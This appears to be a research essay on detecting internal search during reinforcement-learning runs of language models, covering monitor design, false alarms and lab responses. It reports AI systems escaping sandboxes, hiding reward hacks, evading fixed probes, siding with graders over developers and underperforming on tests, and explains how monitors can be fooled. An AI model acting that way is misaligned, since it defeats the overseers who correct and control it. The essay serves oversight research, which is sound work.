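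The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka is less concerned. He suggests that the journalist may have misunderstood the technique, and points out that looping adds computation before the next token, as extra layers would, and doesn't suppress the chain of thought. This is a good reason to judge a model by its total depth rather than by whether it loops. However, loops add depth without adding weights, and some designs let developers change the number of loops after training, so looping may make it much easier to increase depth.

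OpenAI has found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its previous models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research describes the drop as substantial and its cause as unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, offers three other explanations for why OpenAI can rely less and less on CoT monitoring:

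- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

The essay does not mention recurrent depth, but Pachocki is also an author of the November study, which includes architecture among the causes of higher no-CoT ability. Neither source shows how much each cause contributed to the change in Astra.

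The architecture usually stays fixed within a single RL run, so looping alone can't explain why a later checkpoint does better than an earlier one. But RL might teach the model to use its existing loops better. The lab should therefore compare checkpoints at the same number of loops, then repeat the comparison with fewer. If the improvement disappears with fewer loops, the model has probably learned to use the extra depth from looping, and a standard transformer might not have improved as it did.

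### Whether RL creates abilities or brings them out

Researchers disagree about how much RL can add to a base model. Some think it mostly makes good existing methods more common, because it can only reinforce what the model produces when it tries a task. Others think RL can build new abilities, because each update changes what the model tries next. For example, a model that can follow three steps occasionally manages four, learns to do so reliably, and then occasionally manages five.

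A common way to look for existing abilities is to let the base model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the RL-trained model solves it every time, RL may only have made a rare success common. This works for long proofs, which a model is very unlikely to get right by luck, but it doesn't work for the short answers in a no-CoT test. In the toll-road puzzle with sixteen possible end points, a model that guesses has a

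$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{64} \approx 98\%$$

chance of naming the correct one at least once in 64 attempts. Almost any model would appear to have had the ability before RL.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) provides evidence that, on some tasks, RL does more than select from what the base model could already do. It studies why written reasoning sometimes drifts into strange or apparently meaningless language during RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the experiments, drift arose when researchers could not draw the target behaviour out of the base model, but not on tasks the base model could already do under the right conditions. Koller also proves that this kind of RL allows unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning does not.

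This suggests the answer to the debate depends on the task. It also gives a lab an easily obtained hint about where to look, since drifting language may mean the run has reached problems the base model couldn't solve. But the drift occurs in the written reasoning and is not itself a sign of internal search.

Studies of transfer between subjects give mixed evidence. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improves performance in other fields more than supervised fine-tuning does. RL could produce this result by strengthening general skills from pretraining, but a newly learned general skill would transfer too. The paper also cites findings that transfer is uneven and that rarer tasks need more training data. This would make sense if RL has to add more where pretraining supplied less.

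For a monitor, it helps to split the debate into two quantities. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* does this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Let *s* be a score for some trait, such as how strongly the activations represent the cost of a rejected route. Let $\omega$ be the new probability of an output divided by its old one, and let $\Delta s$ be the change in the score when the model reads the same text after an update. The average score then changes by

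$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is the part that comes from producing different outputs, and the transmission term is the part that comes from processing the same output differently.

A lab can measure selection and transmission by running the old and new checkpoints on the same text. Suppose the old checkpoint scores 0.20 on its own outputs and 0.26 on the new checkpoint's outputs, and the new checkpoint scores 0.45 on those same outputs. Selection, the change in what the model writes, then accounts for 0.06 of the rise. Transmission, the change in how the model processes the same text, accounts for 0.19. Most of the rise is transmission, as a lab would expect if RL were building a new internal routine.

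The published experiments mainly show that selection works. In one, researchers used RL to train a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model. To study internal features, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they were reading. This kept the transmission term at zero, so the experiment could not show whether RL creates new features.

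They also warn that transmission is hard to interpret because an update may only move a representation, so the lab would need to compare frozen and retrained probes here too. If the lab reads the activations before the model has produced any output, the whole change is transmission, because the model's outputs can't have affected the activations yet.

### Varied training and general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

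Spreading training over more environments gives a general strategy a larger advantage over a trick that works in only one. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, spread evenly over ten environments. The trick gets 100 chances to be useful, while a strategy that works in every environment gets 1,000. With a hundred environments, the trick gets only ten chances and the general strategy still gets 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument that varied tasks favour search, but they count bits of optimization power instead of training updates.

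The reasoning also applies to search, since comparing the consequences of several actions is useful in almost any environment. Whether it applies to *internal* search is less certain. Written search works across environments too, and models are already much better at it, so varied training might just make them write more thorough plans. Internal search would have the advantage mainly where the model has to act immediately or where the reward penalises long answers.

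The argument also assumes that the model uses the same search mechanism in many environments. Language models seem to use different mechanisms to plan for grammar and for rhymes. If internal search were similarly divided, each routine would be reinforced only on its own tasks, like the trick in the example.

A lab could test this by training copies of a small model with the same amount of RL on one, ten or a hundred types of puzzle. It would leave route puzzles out of all three runs, then test the models on them without letting them write out their reasoning. If the prediction applies to internal search, the model with the most varied training should improve the most, especially on questions that require comparing routes.

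### The comparisons a lab needs

To attribute a change, the lab should run the same tests on four kinds of model:

1. **The base model.** This shows what pretraining and the architecture provide.
2. **The checkpoint just before RL.** Developers commonly train a model to imitate long worked solutions before they begin RL, so this checkpoint may already differ considerably from the base model.
3. **Checkpoints during RL.** These show when the change happened.
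4. **A supervised branch.** The lab starts from the same checkpoint as the RL run and uses the same problems and number of updates, but trains the model only to imitate fixed solutions.

The lab could train the supervised branch on correct solutions that the pre-RL model wrote before the run. If the solutions came from the RL-trained model instead, the branch might learn whatever RL had taught that model. The lab also shouldn't keep replacing the original solutions with the branch's own best new attempts, because that would amount to a simple form of RL.

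Google used a comparison run to explain a different change during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. In a small run that put training pressure on the model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks (exploits of the scoring rule) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and the model used 61% less hacking-related language. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the amount of such language stayed roughly constant. Google could therefore attribute the decline in hacking-related language to pressure on the reasoning rather than to RL in general.

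Duplicating an entire frontier run would be very expensive, but the lab could wait until a test score rises and then branch from the checkpoint just before the rise. With fifty evenly spaced checkpoints, the branch would cover only 2% of the run. The lab should repeat the branch with different random seeds if it can, because two runs may also differ by chance.

The following table uses invented accuracies on the toll-road puzzle, where a model that guesses would score about 6%:

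| Base model | Just before RL | Late in RL | Supervised branch | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 32% | 33% | 32% | Pretraining or architecture |
| 9% | 31% | 32% | 32% | Supervised training before RL |
| 9% | 10% | 31% | 30% | Practice on the tasks, with or without a reward |
| 9% | 10% | 31% | 11% | RL |

The first two patterns don't show an onset during RL, however capable the model is. The third does, but changing the reward probably wouldn't prevent it, because the model learned the same thing without a reward. In the fourth, the reward or the model's own trial and error must have caused the onset.

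The fourth pattern doesn't show whether RL created the ability or brought out one the model already had. To find out, the lab can give the pre-RL checkpoint a little practice at giving immediate answers to other kinds of puzzle, then retest it on the toll-road puzzles. If it now scores about 30%, it probably had most of the ability already. If it still scores about 10%, RL probably created the ability, although the practice may have been too brief to reveal an existing one. The lab should give the late checkpoint the same practice to keep the comparison fair.

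Improvements will often have more than one cause. Suppose the pre-RL checkpoint scores 15%, the late checkpoint 31% and the supervised branch 20%. Practice without a reward could account for about 5 of the 16 points gained during the run, which leaves about 11 for RL. This subtraction is only approximate because the causes may interact. For example, RL might be able to teach search only because the base model was already good.

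Even the base model may have picked up some habits from earlier RL-trained models if its pretraining text includes material they wrote. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase controllability, and Redwood Research warns that shallow models might inherit some dangers from deeper models they learn to imitate. A lab should therefore record which models contributed to the training data and compare a new base model with its predecessors. If no-CoT ability has risen more than the fall in pretraining loss would predict, the architecture and the model-generated data are the obvious things to investigate.

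The lab also needs to store the base model and the pre-RL checkpoint, because better tests may be developed after the run ends. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its chain of thought, but Cheng points out that nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that revealed it did not yet exist.

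## Setting alarm thresholds, checking alarms and responding to them

A lab that tests dozens of checkpoints will see some scores rise by chance and others rise for reasons unrelated to search. Before the run starts, the lab should decide which checkpoints to test, how large a rise counts as an alarm and how it will respond to one. If it waits until the results come in, it will be tempted to explain away any alarm that would be expensive to act on.

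### Choosing which checkpoints to test

The simplest schedule tests checkpoints at a fixed interval of training updates. This can miss changes at the start of a run, when models often change fastest. *WildSci* (2026) describes a model training on multiple-choice science questions. By the fifth step, a program could extract a valid answer from 89% of its responses, and by the twentieth, from about 95%. Accuracy kept rising after that. A lab whose first checkpoint came at step 100 would see one large improvement and could not tell how much of it came from learning the answer format.

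The lab could instead space its tests by compute. Updates tend to use more compute later in a run, as the model's written reasoning grows longer, so this schedule places even fewer tests among the early updates. But it limits the compute lost by returning to the previous checkpoint, which is about 2% of the run's total with fifty equal intervals.

A third option is to test more often after a jump in reward. This concentrates testing on periods when the model's abilities are changing, but a model might begin to search without any jump. In the Craftax survival game, for example, the agent's looping exploration did not show up in the reward curve. Extra tests after a jump also can't show what led up to it, unless the lab saved checkpoints from before the jump.

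These weaknesses suggest combining approaches. The pretraining study *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) saved checkpoints after 100, 350 and 1,250 updates and then at growing intervals up to 30,800, because early changes were rapid and storage was limited. A lab could start an RL run the same way and later switch to saving checkpoints at equal intervals of compute. It could also save temporary checkpoints between tests, deleting them if the next test showed nothing unusual and testing them if there was an alarm or a jump in reward.

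### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose that the lab runs five tests on each of fifty checkpoints, that each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and that the errors are independent. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the calculations that follow. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is

$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$$

and the average number is 2.5.

The standard correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm over the whole run by the number of tests. To keep that risk at 5%, the lab would allow each test a false alarm rate of 5% ÷ 250 = 0.02%. The chance of any false alarm then falls from 92% to 4.9%, but the score has to rise by about 3.5 standard errors to trigger an alarm, up from 2.3. A real improvement that would have crossed the old threshold 80% of the time crosses the new one only 35% of the time. Using about 1.9 times as many test problems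 brings this back to 80%. Adding problems is easy for tests with short answers and harder for tests that involve editing activations.

Errors are rarely independent. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and answer the same problems, so a fluke at one will probably recur at the next. Every comparison also relies on the same measurement of the pre-RL checkpoint. If that measurement happens to be too low, all fifty later checkpoints will seem to have improved more than they have. If the errors were identical at every checkpoint, the chance of a false alarm would be only about 5% without any correction. The real figure is between 5% and 92%. The correction still limits false alarms when errors are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. Because errors can recur, an alarm that lasts for several checkpoints is weaker evidence than it seems. To confirm one, the lab should retest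 both the suspect checkpoint and the pre-RL checkpoint on new problems.

Adding problems until a result looks clear also creates false alarms. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models. Two standard methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% when the researchers checked the results once, at a planned point, but became unreliable when they checked repeatedly. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving a series of ranges that, with a stated probability, all contain the true score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an evaluator who uses one can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

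### How much to believe an alarm

If onset is rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor has a low false alarm rate. Suppose that 5% of runs produce internal search, and that the corrected monitor detects 80% of these and has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in each of the other runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it would raise an alarm in 400 of the 500 that produce search and in 475 of the 9,500 that don't, so about 46% of alarms would be correct. Without the correction for repeated tests, the false alarm rate would be 92%. Even if the monitor then caught every onset, only about 5% of alarms would be correct. That is roughly the share of all runs that produce search, so an alarm would give the lab almost no information.

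Checking each alarm with a second test of a different kind makes confirmed alarms much more reliable. Suppose the second test also detects 80% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, and that its errors are independent of the first test's. It would confirm 320 of the 400 real alarms and about 24 of the 475 false ones. A confirmed alarm would be correct 93% of the time, and 0.25% of runs without search would produce one. However, the two tests together would miss 36% of onsets instead of 20%.

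A second test helps less if it shares a weakness with the first. If it repeated half of the first test's false alarms, an alarm raised by both would be correct only 57% of the time. A compute-scaling test and an edit to the activations make a better pair than two sets of puzzles, because a leaked puzzle or a change in answer format could affect both sets.

On the original figures, an alarm that fails the second test would still have a 15% chance of being real, which is three times the chance before any testing. The lab should therefore test the next few checkpoints more closely before dismissing the alarm.

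### Causes of false alarms

More data will reduce chance errors, but other causes can produce a large rise that recurs every time the lab repeats the same test.

**Leaked test items.** RL may teach a model to retrieve answers it saw in earlier training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public mathematics test. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 55% of the time and answered 54% of these incomplete problems correctly. On a test published after the model's release, the figures were 0% and 2%. Training with random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score but did not reliably improve its performance on newly generated arithmetic.

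The lab can run the same check by leaving out part of each test problem and seeing whether the model still gets the answer. It should also confirm alarms with newly generated problems. Automatic leak detection is less dependable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that even a brief RL run weakens the signals most detectors rely on.

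**RL can improve recall.** In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to its starting level, even though the researchers had removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. The original models could usually produce the same answers when given 256 attempts.

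A lab can therefore sample the pre-RL checkpoint many times on factual questions, where lucky guesses are rare. If the right answer appears, RL has probably just made it easier to retrieve. If it doesn't, the cause remains uncertain, because models after RL also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions whose answers had not appeared in 128 attempts, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the models had stored some of those answers before RL. The toll-road puzzle largely avoids this problem by stating every toll in the prompt.

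**Changed answer format.** A model can score higher just by putting its answers where the scoring program looks for them. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after RL on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, using public scoring programs. Some of the programs accepted only answers inside a box. The models often wrote their answers in ordinary sentences before RL and boxed them afterwards. For four pairs of 7-billion-weight models, 82% of the reported improvement disappeared when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepted either form. For a 32-billion-weight pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the improvement disappeared.

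The lab should save the full text of every answer so that it can rescore all checkpoints with one program, without new sampling or training. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), RL often makes models refuse fewer questions. When the lab compares the accuracy of two checkpoints, it should therefore use only the questions that both tried to answer.

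**Shifted representations.** Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, took probes that detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the underlying models but not the probes. In the worst of 18 cases, the probe then flagged 15% of harmless prompts. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so checking its ranking would not have revealed the problem.

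In a search monitor, the same drift could look like a dramatic onset of search. The lab can detect this drift by running the probe on control prompts that require no planning. If the probe flags more of those as well, the lab should reset the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim's frozen thresholds had drifted most often, resetting them on harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target. Resetting a threshold requires many control prompts. With a thousand, a 1% threshold depends on only the ten highest scores, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that 23 independent examples were too few to set even a 10% threshold.

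**Planning that was there before the run.** Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, described a small Qwen model and its RL checkpoints with a single set of features, so each feature meant the same thing throughout training. RL mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding these features to the original model reproduced about 80% of the improvement from RL. In a related mathematics model, RL corrected 29 wrong answers, but the original model could solve all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Much longer training modestly improved reasoning, so these results don't rule out new abilities in a frontier run.

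If the planning predates the RL run, the alarm has correctly detected it, but the run did not cause it. The lab can check for this by making the same edits to the pre-RL checkpoint. It should do so even if that checkpoint fails the task, since Hanna and Ameisen found some planning features in models that usually failed.

### What the monitor can miss

A run without alarms is stronger evidence against internal search when the monitor detects more of the real onsets. If the chance of search starts at 5%, a run without alarms lowers it to about 1% with a detection rate of 80%, but only to 3.7% with a detection rate of 30%. Nobody has measured this rate for internal search in a frontier model, and 80% may be optimistic. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, probes that ranked examples very well on two safety tests detected only 64% and 72% of cases when the researchers limited false alarms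 to 5%.

A lab could estimate the monitor's detection rate by testing it on models that are known to search. It would train copies of the pre-RL checkpoint to solve route puzzles without writing out their reasoning, edit their activations to confirm that they compare routes internally, and then check whether the monitor flags them. This would still overestimate the detection rate for kinds of planning that the lab hasn't thought of.

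A test on a chess network may have failed because it looked for plans in the wrong form. Researchers trained a decoder to turn activations back into board positions, then applied it to the intermediate layers of an AlphaZero-type network, which learns board games by playing against itself. They hoped to see the positions the network was evaluating. The method had worked on networks trained to count the living cells after a few steps of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, where the decoded grids had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the real ones. On chess, the decoder often produced the current position with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. The researchers recognised that the network might not be searching, or might represent its plans more abstractly than as whole boards.

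Later work on Leela Chess Zero makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for information about individual moves in the network's activations on the squares where pieces would land. They chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Disrupting the activations on that move's destination square lowered the odds of the right first move by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. These results show that a chess network can look ahead without storing future board positions, but they do not prove that the AlphaZero network was planning, because Leela is a different network.

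Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz found that disrupting the squares for one line often made Leela choose another, as one would expect if it considers both. The player's third move strongly influenced the first in some types of puzzle and barely influenced it in others, depending on which moves landed on the same squares. A test set with only the latter types would have shown little look-ahead at that distance.

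This is a serious problem for language models, whose RL runs cover far more varied tasks. The lab can reduce it by drawing some test problems from every major group of tasks in the run and reporting the results for each group separately.

Some plans are also spread over many components. Ma and Rui had to edit five attention heads together before a planned rhyme changed, so a lab that finds no effect from editing single components should try editing several at once.

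A monitor that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a gradual onset. Suppose the gain from extra computation rises by 0.2 points per checkpoint, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 1.7 points. No single step would come close to the alarm threshold of about 6 points, even though the gain would rise by 10 points over fifty checkpoints. A comparison with the pre-RL checkpoint would typically cross the threshold around the thirtieth checkpoint. Fitting a line through all the results so far could detect the trend around the eighteenth, if the errors were independent.

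Tests that check only answers can also miss look-ahead, because a network's output can override it. Sandmann and colleagues found that this happened in Leela on 8,648 puzzles, all of which such a test would count as failures. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles under the same selection rules.

A language model might also recognise a test and behave differently, for instance by giving worse answers on purpose. The lab can make this harder by mixing test problems in with ordinary tasks and matching their style. It can also compare the model's answers with its activations. If a probe finds the correct route and editing the activations shows that the model can use it, but the model keeps giving a different answer, the lab should investigate. Neither method is reliable against a model that can tell tests from ordinary tasks.

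### Why the monitor should not be part of the reward

If a lab penalises the model whenever the monitor detects signs of internal search, training could easily remove the signs and leave the search in place. The penalty would favour any change that lowers the monitor's reading. The model could stop searching, but it would then lose reward on every task where search helps. It could also keep searching and represent its plans in a form that the probe can't read, which may reduce its reward very little.

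Experiments with other kinds of monitor support this concern. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a monitored score fell while the behaviour continued. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to avoid activations that a probe associated with harmful content. When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon learned to avoid those activations but went on giving harmful answers.

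The same study provides the best evidence against a complete ban on such training. When the researchers kept updating the probe to match the changing model, harmful answers became much less common, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmful content. But they could confirm the improvement by reading the answers. This also showed that one model had begun to treat a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about cooking, which nobody could have learned from the probe's score. Internal search can't be checked this way, because a model can give the same answer with or without it. Until a reliable independent measure of it exists, labs should keep the monitor out of the reward.

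The lab can also put pressure on the monitor by accident. Suppose that it responds to an alarm by rerunning the same stretch of training with a new random seed, and that every rerun again produces search, which the monitor misses 20% of the time. After five reruns, there is a

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

chance that at least one has passed without an alarm. If the lab keeps that one, it has selected for a model that evades the monitor. It should therefore change the tasks or rewards before a rerun, count every attempt, and reserve at least one test that plays no part in these decisions.

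### A graded response

Most alarms will probably be false, so the lab should start with easy checks and stop the run only if it finds stronger evidence. The first checks rule out the most common errors, and the later ones determine what the model is doing and whether it matters.

| Step | Evidence needed to go further | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on new problems and rescore all answers with one program | The rise recurs at a similar size | Monitoring team |
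| Retrain the probes and reset their thresholds | The new probes beat their pre-RL scores, with no similar rise on control prompts | Monitoring team |
| Edit the activations | The model's choices change as predicted, and more than they do after random edits | Monitoring team, with a reviewer from outside it |
| Compare with earlier checkpoints | The edits have much less effect before the suspected onset | Monitoring team, with the same reviewer |
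| Widen the behavioural tests | The model searches on important tasks, or uses search in ways that the lab did not intend | Head of safety |
| Slow, hold or roll back the run | Confirmed search together with a specific risk, or a risk that the lab cannot assess while training continues | Head of safety for a short hold, senior executives for anything longer |

The lab shouldn't end an investigation just because one step fails. Retrained probes may find nothing because they target the wrong concept, so an unexplained rise that recurs on new problems still justifies trying some edits. If the edits have the same effect on the pre-RL checkpoint, RL did not create the planning, but the lab should still test how the model uses it.

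The run can continue during the first four steps if the lab saves checkpoints more often and sets a deadline for finishing them. Otherwise, the model may have changed considerably by the time the results arrive. The first step could take only hours because it needs just short answers. Designing and checking new edits could take much longer, so the lab has good reason to prepare them on the pre-RL checkpoint.

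The wider behavioural tests matter because search alone is not a reason to stop. A model that compares routes before answering a route puzzle is working as intended. The lab should be more worried if the model plans to exploit the scoring rule, if its written reasoning leaves out a plan that edits show to be guiding its actions, or if it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

The last step is to slow the run, hold it or roll it back, depending on the evidence. Slowing the run, for example by removing the tasks on which the signs appeared, makes sense when the lab suspects those tasks but has found no serious misbehaviour. A hold stops all updates and keeps the current weights, which makes sense when the possible harm is serious and the lab needs time to investigate. OpenAI paused training in 2026, so a hold is a realistic option. Rolling back discards training, so the lab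 needs good evidence that the ability appeared after the checkpoint it would return to.

The people responsible for finishing the run on time should provide information but should not be able to dismiss an alarm. The head of safety should have the authority to order a short hold without their consent, because it could be too late for a hold to help by the time people meet. Senior executives would then decide whether to extend the hold, roll back the run or resume it. They should record their reasons for any decision, including one to resume, and state which results would change their minds.

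## What labs already monitor during training and what a search monitor would add

A lab that adopted this response could build on existing work. OpenAI already checks activations throughout the RL runs in which its strongest models use tools, and Anthropic is developing ways to do similar monitoring. OpenAI also paused RL training twice in 2026 after its models got past security controls. But these labs are looking for misconduct rather than search, and either can occur without the other.

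### How OpenAI monitors its runs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Activation classifiers, which do the same job as probes, check the model's activations at every token it produces. Anything they flag as suspicious goes to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

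OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A search alarm is less urgent, because a model that has learned to compare routes is probably no more dangerous an hour later, whereas one that has broken into a server can do damage within minutes.

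The requirement covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended the monitoring to everything Astra does with tools. The requirement does not cover RL on mathematics problems without tools, although that is an obvious place to look for internal search.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computation a model uses to produce outputs, and an RL run also needs compute to update the weights. In a hypothetical run where inference made up 60% of the compute, monitoring would add about 12% to the total.

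OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a detection system that, by 29 October, had four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats training monitoring as one of several sources of evidence. The others include fixed test sets, monitoring of models in use inside the company, and audits that try to expose misalignment.

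### The two pauses

In July, OpenAI said that its models had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI then stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, and meanwhile used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

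OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitor flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A lab that plans to pause a run after an alarm should therefore rehearse the pause.

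Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and assigning teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what these agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* specifies that RL training restarted. It is unclear whether this included the large run that OpenAI put on hold in August.

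Outside reviewers have also found gaps in the monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that they had not verified the fixes.

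### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. But Lindsey (2026) later wrote in the Anthropic interpretability team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed hacking exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

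Lindsey's team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now puts more effort into safety research that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including catching misaligned behaviour during training and deployment. One priority is detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right, because descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false details.

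Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates compute. None of these concerns planning. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

Less is public about Google DeepMind's training runs. The comparison in the Gemini 4 Argon safety card shows that Google has tracked whether a model in training mentions its reward hacks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes probes as effective monitors that need little compute, but it isn't clear whether Google monitors its largest runs with them.

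No lab appears to have reported testing the checkpoints of a frontier RL run for internal search. The closest published results are about no-CoT ability, which is the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has studied what increases this ability.

A misconduct monitor can't do the job of a search monitor, because search and misconduct can occur separately. Suppose two coding agents each have to repair a program that fails a test. One compares three possible repairs in its activations and chooses the best. The other deletes the test out of habit, because deleting tests happened to earn reward in training. A misconduct monitor should flag the deletion, while a search monitor should respond to the first agent's comparison of repairs, even though nothing is wrong with it.

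A search monitor could still use the existing systems. OpenAI already reads activations at every token, so running one more probe would add little compute. Finding data to train the probe on is harder, because an ordinary coding task doesn't come with a list of the repairs the model considered and rejected.

### Tracking reward-seeking through one run

Researchers have done something closer to the proposed monitoring, but for a property other than search. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether RL had taught the model to do what its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

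Ordinary tests can't answer this question, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers then behave identically. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They wrote two matched sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
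2. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task, in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish only by breaking that promise.
4. They measured how far the copies' behaviour differed.

They could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code in the style the users preferred.

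The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 samples for each result.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For coding tasks, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

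where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of the same behaviour under the two beliefs. Applied to the broken promises, this gives 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.21 for the late one. In other words, believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in the run and multiplied them by 68 later.

The coding tests covered harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as RL continued, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed any new document more readily, the gap would have grown for every pair.

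The honesty result is less clear than it looks in the table. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because both drew attention to honesty. Some of the difference between checkpoints may therefore come from how the documents affected them in general. The checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

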